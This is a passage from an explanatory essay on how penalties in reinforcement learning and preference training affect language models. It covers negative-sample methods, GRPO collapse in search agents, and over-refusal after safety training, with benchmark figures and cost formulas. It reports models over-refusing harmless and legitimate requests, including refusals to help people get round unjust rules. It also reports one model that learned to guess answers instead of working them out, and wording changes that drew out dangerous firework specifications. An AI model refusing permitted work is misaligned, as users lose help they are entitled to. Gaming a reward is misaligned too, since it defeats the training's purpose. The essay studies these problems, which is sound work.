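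Positive-only training has no such limit, although in theory the two halves are equivalent. If $P$ is the total probability of all correct answers to a problem, positive-only training maximises $P$ and negative-only training minimises $1-P$, which is the same goal. But a real run uses only eight sampled answers to a problem at a time. If all eight are correct, negative-only training changes nothing. Positive-only training makes those eight more likely and other correct answers less likely, and the model then samples the eight more often in later rounds. This probably explains much of the lost variety.

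Penalising a wrong answer moves its probability mainly to the model's other likely tokens, so the penalty helps only if the right token is among them. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "6" a probability of 0.50, the correct answer "7" 0.40, and another wrong number the remaining 0.10. Penalising "6" once, with a step size of 1, raises "7" to 0.59. If "7" instead starts at 0.01 and the other wrong number at 0.49, the same penalty raises the other wrong number to 0.72, and "7" falls to 0.009.

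### When the model has no better answer

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on logic puzzles as well as mathematics, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Before | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
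| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On puzzles that the models could hardly ever solve, they didn't improve when trained with penalties alone, but rewarding their rare successes helped considerably. The researchers conclude that training with penalties alone works when a model is already good at the task. Llama's results in mathematics don't quite fit this rule. The researchers classed Llama and mathematics as a weak match between model and task, yet penalties alone produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points that Llama gained from penalties and rewards together.

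The same experiments suggest caution about results from Qwen models. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, and rewarding *incorrect* answers raised it to 57.0%. Llama got worse with both. Penalties on wrong answers took Qwen well beyond 57%, so they did carry information about correctness, but about 60% of their gain could have come from training with rewards unrelated to correctness.

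Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with penalties alone matched combining rewards and penalties, but didn't beat it, when the model was given 32 attempts per problem. A distilled model, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, got worse with either rewards or penalties alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and ended up writing garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

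Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone. Adding rewards at a tenth of their normal strength prevented this, and the resulting model scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results with rewards at half the weight of penalties. Both results support making penalties stronger than rewards, while keeping some reward to stabilise the model.

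### Convincing mistakes as rejected answers

If a model already avoids crude errors, penalising more of them should teach it little. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate model to produce wrong solutions that look right. This model earned the highest reward when its solution reached a wrong answer, followed the required format, and scored well with both a reward model and a judge of its reasoning. Correct solutions earned little, and badly formatted ones lost a point.

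The reward model scored these convincing wrong solutions almost as highly as correct ones. They tended to rest on a false fact or a misremembered theorem, while ordinary wrong solutions more often contained visible logical errors. The researchers then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. They used each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers and either ordinary or convincing wrong solutions as the rejected ones.

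| Model | After reinforcement learning | DPO with ordinary mistakes | DPO with convincing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks, five of them mathematical. The paper reports lower averages because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight. Convincing mistakes were the only rejected answers that improved all three models. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but the scores rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, or 1.0% to 1.7% in relative terms. The harm from ordinary mistakes is clearer than the benefit from convincing ones, at least for the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost more than four points.

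*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) likewise reports that well-designed wrong options in multiple-choice questions make reinforcement learning more effective. But a convincing mistake resembles a correct answer, so penalising it in DPO can also lower the probability of the correct answer.

### Near misses under GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for the same problem in GRPO. They had small models write eight answers to a maths question, made one GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. They reset the model before each new question. The update was supposed to make the correct answers more likely, but some barely gained probability and others lost it. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement.

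Without the penalties, correct answers to many of the worst-affected problems gained several times as much. The wrong answers to these problems were often almost correct. One reached the right result but presented it in the wrong format. GRPO penalised every token in these wrong answers equally, including tokens that also appeared in the correct answers.

Removing all penalties made the final model slightly worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five maths benchmarks before training, 41.1% after GRPO and 39.8% after training with rewards only. Penalties therefore accounted for 1.3 of the 22 points gained. This difference is uncertain, since half of it comes from a single problem in AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

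Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), keeps the penalties but weakens them on the tokens that do the most collateral damage. For each token $k'$ in a wrong answer, it computes

$$s_{k'}=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\,h_{k'}\rangle$$

Here $h_{k'}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts that token, and $h_{i,k}$ is the embedding for token $k$ of correct answer $i$. The weight $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that penalising the token would hold down the probability of the correct answers. This score resembles the CHES score for preference pairs, but is used to identify individual tokens rather than whole pairs.

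The method sets a threshold to decide which scores are too high. It computes the same kind of score for the tokens of the correct answers, averages the scores within each answer, and multiplies the lowest average by a scale factor. Tokens that score above this threshold receive a reduced penalty or none.

In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30, and the correct count is nine. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight. The high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are part of a sound method. NTHR penalises these tokens less than the rest of the answer.

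In the single-update tests, sparing the high-scoring tokens made the correct answers gain more probability on every problem. Sparing an equal number of random tokens helped much less. The table shows the average scores after full training.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
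| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

One extra AIME problem accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain in the third row, so the consistent direction of the results across rows is better evidence than any single row. The models are also all small.

### How much of a wrong answer is right?

When a solution is long, a penalty for its wrong answer can fall on a lot of sound reasoning. According to *InT* (2026), more than 60% of the first errors in a set of wrong solutions came after the 50th step. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that even failed solutions contained a great deal worth learning. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 solutions that had all reached wrong answers raised its score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 42%, while imitating the same number of correct solutions raised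 it to 53%.

Yang and colleagues next trained a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of its own solutions. They used a language model and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, to check each step of the wrong solutions. Halving the penalty on steps that passed both checks raised the average over four benchmarks from 67.4% to 68.5%. Training on correct solutions alone lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.6% to 62.9%, so penalising the wrong solutions was useful here too.

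The two judges disagreed widely about which steps to protect from the penalty. The language model accepted steps containing 55% of the tokens in the wrong solutions, the process reward model accepted 32%, and both accepted only 22%. Protecting only the steps that both accepted gave the best average result on the two AIME tests, though using either judge alone also beat a uniform penalty.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes another method, VPPO, which looks for the first wrong step, rewards everything before it and penalises everything after it. This suits a solution that goes wrong once, but models that reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and recover, so VPPO can penalise sound steps that follow the mistake.

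### Collapse in search agents

A search agent works over several turns, writing one or more queries and reading the documents they return before it answers a question. If the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalises every turn, including searches that found the right documents.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models this way, and all four collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they examined most closely, the probability of correct answers stagnated, then fell steadily from about step 60 while rewards were still rising, and dropped sharply after step 120. A developer who watched only the rewards would have noticed the problem late.

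By around step 140, about 60% of the wrong runs began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct run, so training was rewarding and penalising nearly identical first steps. The documents added to the problem because the model was less confident when it continued from text it hadn't written. A penalty has a larger effect when confidence is low, and it lowers confidence further. The researchers call this loop a death spiral.

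They stopped it by adding an extra loss. This loss applies only when an update lowers the total probability of a search or answer in a run with a non-negative advantage, and only to the tokens that lost probability. Training became stable, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks. GRPO had peaked at 35.0% before collapsing. PPO, which is less prone to collapse, reached 43.1% without the new loss, so much of the gain over GRPO may come from preventing collapse.

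Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated that 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised in Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. They counted a step as probably correct if every document it retrieved had also appeared in a successful run. They attribute the collapse more to an imbalance between penalties and rewards than to penalties on correct steps. Penalties outweighed rewards for almost all of training, so the model moved away from fluent but wrong answers without enough reward to keep its output fluent.

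Their method, CalibAdv, addresses both problems. It multiplies the penalty on each search by $1-c$, where $c$ is the share of the retrieved documents that also appear in successful runs, and it scales up the rewards for correct final answers until they balance the penalties. On seven benchmarks, which scored word overlap with the correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 with CalibAdv, 54.7 with the earlier fix and 49.2 with plain GRPO. The earlier fix produced no usable version of Qwen2.5-3B in this test, although the inventors of that fix had reported success with models of that size.

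Misplaced blame can also penalise useless actions too little. *My FAULT* (2026) reports that when agents failed a task, GRPO gave steps that accomplished nothing about half the blame they would get from an even split. A method in which the agent diagnoses its own failures gave those steps 3.67 times an even share, though these figures come from single training runs.

### What the successful penalties had in common

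The best-supported condition is that the penalised answers are reliably judged to be wrong. In one test, Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that rejected solutions reach a wrong answer, so correct solutions could be rejected too. DPO then lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the five maths benchmarks from 33.3% to 27.0%, whereas the full method had raised it to 34.5%. The average on the other two benchmarks fell from 57.9% to 49.8%. Di and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected solutions were correct, but the harm from penalising good answers was evidently much larger than the benefit from penalising convincing mistakes.

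Sampling from the current model is useful but neither necessary nor sufficient. It is the reason a penalty fades as a mistake becomes rare. Yet the search agents collapsed while training on their own runs, and Di and colleagues got their small improvement from solutions that another model had written. (That model had started out as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its mistakes may still have been plausible to at least one of the models they trained.)

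Penalising only the faulty step matters more as answers grow longer. Zhu and colleagues penalised every token of a wrong solution equally and still got good results, perhaps because their models were nearly certain of most of the sound tokens. *TTPO* (2026) points out that in ordinary GRPO, rewards for correct answers also offset mistaken penalties on sound tokens. With search agents, these rewards weren't enough to offset the penalties. Training on penalties alone removes this protection entirely, which may be one reason why negative-only training eventually went wrong.

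### What is missing when the judgement concerns tone or character?

Suppose a rater rejects a reply for being too blunt. A developer can easily sample such replies from the current model and train on-policy, but usually can't get a reliable verdict on them, because bluntness, unlike arithmetic, has no answer key and another rater might have preferred the reply. Zhu and colleagues leave subjective tasks as an open question. They also note that developers who use a reward model often subtract the average score of a batch, so the same reply can earn a reward in one batch and a penalty in another.

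There is also often no single faulty step to penalise. A rater can sometimes point to one, such as an insult or a stock opening like "Okay", and a method like NTHR might then spare the rest of the reply. But a reply can be cold because of its length, word choice and omissions together, rather than any single token. Penalising the whole reply also penalises its content, which may have been accurate and useful.

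In mathematics, a checker can also correct the side effects of its own penalties. If penalising one wrong number makes another more likely, the checker penalises that one too, and this can continue until the right answer is the most likely. But raters who penalise a model for asking which plant a user has will probably approve of the direct answer that replaces the question. They never meet the user whose orchid needed different soil, so further training of the same kind strengthens the mistake.

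## Why does training against harmful answers also remove harmless ones?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it also refuse some harmless ones. This over-refusal is the best-measured side effect of such training, because researchers can write requests that nearly everyone would call harmless, such as asking where to buy a can of coke, and count how many a model refuses.

Many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but shares most of its words with a question about killing a person. A model that learns to refuse the second question may also become less likely to answer the first.

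### From XSTest to recent system cards

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe ones that closely resembled them. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. The researchers attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning models react too strongly to certain words. Training wasn't the only cause, because full refusals fell to 14% without the system prompt that came with Llama 2, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation.

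Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used language models to turn harmful requests into 80,000 harmless ones. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of a hard set of safe prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 13%, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

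The refusal rates on the hard set are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues chose its roughly 1,000 prompts from those that at least three large or new models had refused. Some of those refusals may also have been right. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed their safety filter, or 1,440 prompts, were harmful. Selecting prompts that several models had refused could have concentrated the harmful ones in the hard set.

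A more recent audit seems to contradict the correlation. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
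|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model could pass the latter test by correcting a harmful premise instead of refusing. One unusual model, Airavata, is also much of the reason the correlation was near zero. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, a modest trade-off. The two judge models agreed closely about refusals (r = 0.99) but much less about unsafe answers (r = 0.36), which makes any relation harder to detect. Still, Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests.

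The audit also found refusals that depended on who a prompt mentioned. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. The models seem to have reacted to the name of the group, which can appear in both hate speech and statements of pride.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) paraphrased about 2,000 borderline requests and found that models often accepted one version and refused another. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of all the prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 2%. Some of the refusals may be defensible, since the researchers deliberately kept prompts with middling risk scores and used a fairly loose test for equal meaning.

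Developers now report low over-refusal in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. In 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the areas its usage policy covers, and said that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. But progress hasn't been steady. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier card, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Many of those refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking. The trade-off also persists in some areas. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in a coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

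### Two ways to teach a refusal

Most experiments on the causes of over-refusal use supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training doesn't mark any answer as bad, so helpful answers become less likely only because the refusals become more likely. The logits change as they do under a penalty, but with the signs reversed, so the refusal's logit rises and the others fall. The logit of the most likely alternative falls most, and in a helpful model that alternative is usually a helpful answer.

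An explicit penalty lowers the probability of a harmful answer, but the lost probability may not go to a refusal. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of refusals can even make a model refuse less.

With either method, changing how the model responds to one prompt also changes how it responds to prompts it represents similarly. Suppose the model can only refuse or help, and training raises its chance of refusing a harmful request from 5% to 95%. This adds about 6 to the log-odds of refusal. A harmless request that started with a 0.7% chance of refusal then gets a share of that increase, which depends on how similar it is to the harmful one. The shares below are invented.

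| Share of the increase that carries over | Chance of refusing the harmless request |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 7% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 45% |

The refusal rate for ordinary requests would hardly change, but the model could refuse almost half of the harmless requests that look most like harmful ones. Stronger safety training would raise all these refusal rates unless it also taught the model to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

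### Tracking refusals as they spread

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this spread in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. The training was supervised and used no explicit penalties. Afterwards, both models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%.

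The researchers then tracked how likely the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B was to refuse three questions as they trained it. The questions asked how to terminate people the user dislikes, how to eliminate jobs at a company, and what happens when a hurricane forms. At regular points, the researchers added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Even for the hurricane question, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

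A test that always takes the model's most likely reply would miss this rise in refusals, because the most likely reply to the hurricane prompt would still be an answer. A chatbot that samples its replies could refuse that prompt about one time in ten. Refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts.

To explain why the training also removes harmless answers, Lu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{K}$, a quantity from Ren and Sutherland's account of training that measures how strongly an update on one prompt affects another. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The value between harmful prompts and their lookalikes started high and stayed high, so the safety training hadn't taught the model to separate them.

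A correlation between similarity and refusal wouldn't prove that one causes the other, but the researchers also changed the similarity directly. Before the safety training, they added a stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. They compared this with the simpler remedy of adding harmless lookalikes and suitable answers to the ordinary training data.

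| Model | Training | Safe OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals only | 72% | 72% |
| | With lookalikes added | 69% | 77% |
| | With representations separated first | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals only | 34% | 95% |
| | With lookalikes added | 53% | 95% |
| | With representations separated first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals only | 59% | 93% |
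| | With lookalikes added | 59% | 91% |
| | With representations separated first | 85% | 91% |

("Refusals only" still includes the 20,000 ordinary examples.) Separating the representations made all three models more willing to answer safe prompts, with little or no loss of safety. This supports the idea that similarity is a cause. However, the extra stage lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a set of science questions from 45% to 39%. The lookalikes added as training examples helped only one of the three models, possibly because there were just 250 of them, all from XSTest.

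### Harmless words in harmful requests

A harmful request is mostly made of harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The words "filing cabinet", "documents" and "office" are harmless, and so is the phrase "explain the steps". But a training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate these words with refusing. The researchers call such cues refusal triggers.

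The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. The filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The last rewrite of the filing-cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

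The researchers next fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B whose publisher had removed its tendency to refuse. They used supervised refusals and ordinary examples, weighting refusals at 0.2 in the loss. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 4% | 71% |
| First rewrite | 3% | 71% |
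| Second rewrite | 3% | 64% |
| Third rewrite | 2% | 45% |

Rewording the requests had almost no effect on how often the model refused, but removing details such as the filing cabinet reduced refusals. Lexical overfitting therefore seems too narrow an explanation, because the model was reacting to the situation a request described as well as to particular words. But the model still refused almost half of even the vaguest requests, which suggests that it had also become more inclined to refuse in general.

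In a comparison relevant to penalties, Xue and colleagues also trained the same model by reinforcement learning (PPO), using a rule to check whether each sampled answer was harmful. Both runs below used the same harmful requests, with Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, as the harmless data. The table shows refusal rates on harmless requests.

| Test | Before training | Supervised refusals | Reinforcement learning |
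|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| General questions (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 7% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 17% | 100% | 98% |

After supervised training on refusals, the model refused nearly everything, including sums. When trained by reinforcement learning with explicit penalties instead, it still answered requests about mathematics and databases but refused nearly all requests that looked harmful. The penalties therefore also caused over-refusal, but the harmless requests the model refused were more similar to the harmful ones it was trained to refuse.

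One possible reason is that a supervised example keeps raising the probability of one exact refusal, even after the model has learned to refuse with different wording. On-policy penalties, by contrast, fade once the model stops producing harmful answers, and the penalty for drift keeps the model close to where it started. The researchers compared the two methods on a single model and detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact rates are less reliable than the contrast between the methods.

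Replacing Alpaca with only 248 harmless requests built from the triggers greatly reduced wrongful refusals. After supervised training, the model refused 1% of the maths problems and 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their original level, but their figures for this run show the model refusing 21% of general questions, up from 5% before training. With reinforcement learning, the trigger-based data cut refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but raised compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench from 8% to 25%.

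### Requests to get round a bad rule

The tests so far use requests that are harmless once a reader understands them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that doesn't deserve obedience. For example, a journalist might want to evade an authoritarian government's censors, or a tenant to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families.

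The researchers had a language model write 1,290 cases. The rule was fair in some of them. In the others it was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly or allowed for a justified exception. An automatic check discarded cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. The researchers then collected answers from 18 configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.

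The models failed to help in 75% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience. Some of those cases required knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system. In the rest, the models still failed to help 60% of the time. They did treat the two kinds of rule somewhat differently, since they helped people evade fair rules in only 4% of cases.

Grok 4 helped most often, in 58% of the cases with a bad rule, but it also helped in 34% of those with a fair one. GPT-5.4's five configurations helped in 8% to 11% of the cases with a bad rule. A model that is more willing to help therefore doesn't necessarily judge rules better. The judge model rated more than half of the refusals as having addressed whether the rule was legitimate, although human reviewers thought it gave this rating too readily.

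The refusals counted in this study include sympathetic replies that sent the user to a lawyer or a complaints office, which would be good advice in some of these situations. The models also had no way to check a user's story, and a fraudster could tell a similar one. The study doesn't compare models before and after safety training. Its results are what one would expect if models had learned to refuse requests about fraud and hacking and then extended those refusals to rule-breaking in general, but they don't show that this happened.

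### Judging the answer as well as the request

If a model decides whether to refuse based only on the request, users can change its decision by rewording the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found this in OpenAI's o3. The model gave the full electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance when the request used technical language, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

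Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is safe-completion training. It begins with supervised examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply as

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $s$ measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy and $h$ how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Invented scores for one risky request show the effect.

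| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This reward still penalises harmful answers, but it also gives a bare refusal a low score, so a model can't score well by refusing everything, which would work under a reward for safety alone. But the result depends on the scales. If the alternatives in the last row had scored 0.4 for helpfulness instead of 0.6, the answer with the minor violation would have scored higher than they did.

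OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety about the same when the intent was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

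Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, evaluated the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also beat o3 on safety and helpfulness, but those models differ in many other ways.

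These are good results, but they show only a modest reduction in over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues report a small gain in helpfulness on clearly benign prompts, where a refusal is most obviously a mistake, and a large gain on malicious prompts, where a refusal with advice scores higher than a bare one. The method also does not always give users more of what they ask for. GPT-5 withheld the firework specifications that o3 had supplied and offered a checklist for the manufacturer instead. The checklist is safer, but a licensed professional planning a display would have lost a useful answer.

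Other researchers are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives at runtime, without further training.

### How much caution is worth its cost?

Some over-refusal is worth accepting, because a harmful answer can cost far more than a needless refusal. A biologist who doesn't get an answer loses some time, while someone who gets help with a biological weapon could kill many people. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of answering it if it is, and $R$ the cost of refusing it if it isn't. Refusing has the lower expected cost when $qH>(1-q)R$, which means

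$$q>\frac{R}{R+H}$$

If answering a harmful request is four times as bad as needlessly refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 20%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and at 10,000 times it is about 0.01%. A single threshold for every subject would therefore be too strict for shoplifting, too lax for biological weapons, or both.

$H$ should include only the harm that the answer adds. Explaining how thieves usually steal is useful to a shopkeeper and adds little harm, because it tells a thief little that isn't already common knowledge. $R$ also varies. Refusing to explain the physical effects of self-injury could be harmful if the person asking needs to know whether to see a doctor.

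Even an accurate model will refuse many harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests on some subject are harmful, and that the model refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It then refuses 95 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 53 needless refusals for each harmful request it stops. These refusals do more good than harm only if answering a harmful request is more than about 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

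A partial answer can improve on both choices. Suppose it leaves a fraction $a$ of the harm possible and loses a fraction $b$ of the value to an honest user. It has the lowest expected cost when the odds of harm, $q/(1-q)$, lie between

$$\frac{bR}{(1-a)H}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{(1-b)R}{aH}$$

Such a range exists whenever $a+b$ is less than one. If $H$ is 100 times $R$, and a general answer removes 95% of the harm but only 40% of the value, it is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.4% and 11%. A model that could only comply or refuse would have to refuse whenever the chance of harm was above 1%. This helps explain how safe completions could make answers more useful without making them less safe.

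Caution is justified only when refusing prevents some harm. No plausible value of $H$ justifies refusing school maths problems or a question about how hurricanes form, because the chance of harm is practically zero. When safety training makes a model refuse such requests too, users lose good answers with no gain in safety.

A developer can also put some of the caution outside the model, in classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses. They still blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. Developers can adjust a classifier's threshold for one subject without retraining the model, whereas a refusal habit learned in training can affect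 the model's answers on every subject.

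## What does a penalty teach a model about its own character?

Penalising an answer may also make a model less like the sort of character who would give it. If raters keep rejecting clarifying questions, the model may become less careful in general as well as less inclined to ask. This could affect answers that share no wording or subject matter with the rejected ones.

This idea follows from the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). A persona is a character that a model presents, with traits that carry over from one situation to another. They argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, because predicting a speech or a story requires predicting what the people in it would do. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, who answers users.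 Every training example is then evidence about the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a person who would give that answer in that situation, which can bring in traits the answer itself doesn't show.

### Penalties as evidence

A strict version of the idea treats training as Bayesian updating. The model starts with a weight $P(c)$ for each character $c$ that the Assistant might be, and training on an answer raises the weight of the characters most likely to give it. Marks and colleagues mostly discuss answers that training favours. For an answer $y$ that training rules out, Bayes' rule gives

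$$P(c\mid\text{not }y)=P(c)\,\frac{1-P(y\mid c)}{1-P(y)}$$

where $P(y\mid c)$ is the chance that character $c$ would give the answer, and $P(y)$ is the average of that chance over all the characters.

Suppose the model gives equal weight to a careful adviser, who asks which plant the user has 70% of the time, and a brisk expert, who asks 10% of the time. On average, the model asks 40% of the time, as in the repotting example. Ruling out the question halves the careful adviser's weight, from 50% to 25%. Suppose also that the careful adviser asks a question before advising on a medicine 90% of the time, and the brisk expert 20%. The chance that the model asks such a question then falls from 55% to 38%, even though no rater objected to questions about medicines.

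By the same rule, a penalty on a rare answer is weak evidence about character. If the careful adviser gives an answer 5% of the time and the brisk expert gives it 1% of the time, training on that answer raises the adviser's weight from 50% to 83%, but ruling it out lowers the weight only to 49%. Demonstrations should therefore shape a persona more than penalties do, unless the penalties target something the model often does.

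Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Off-policy DPO, for instance, can keep lowering the probability of an answer that is already rare, which might change the character more than this calculation suggests. Marks and colleagues also think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### What researchers have tested

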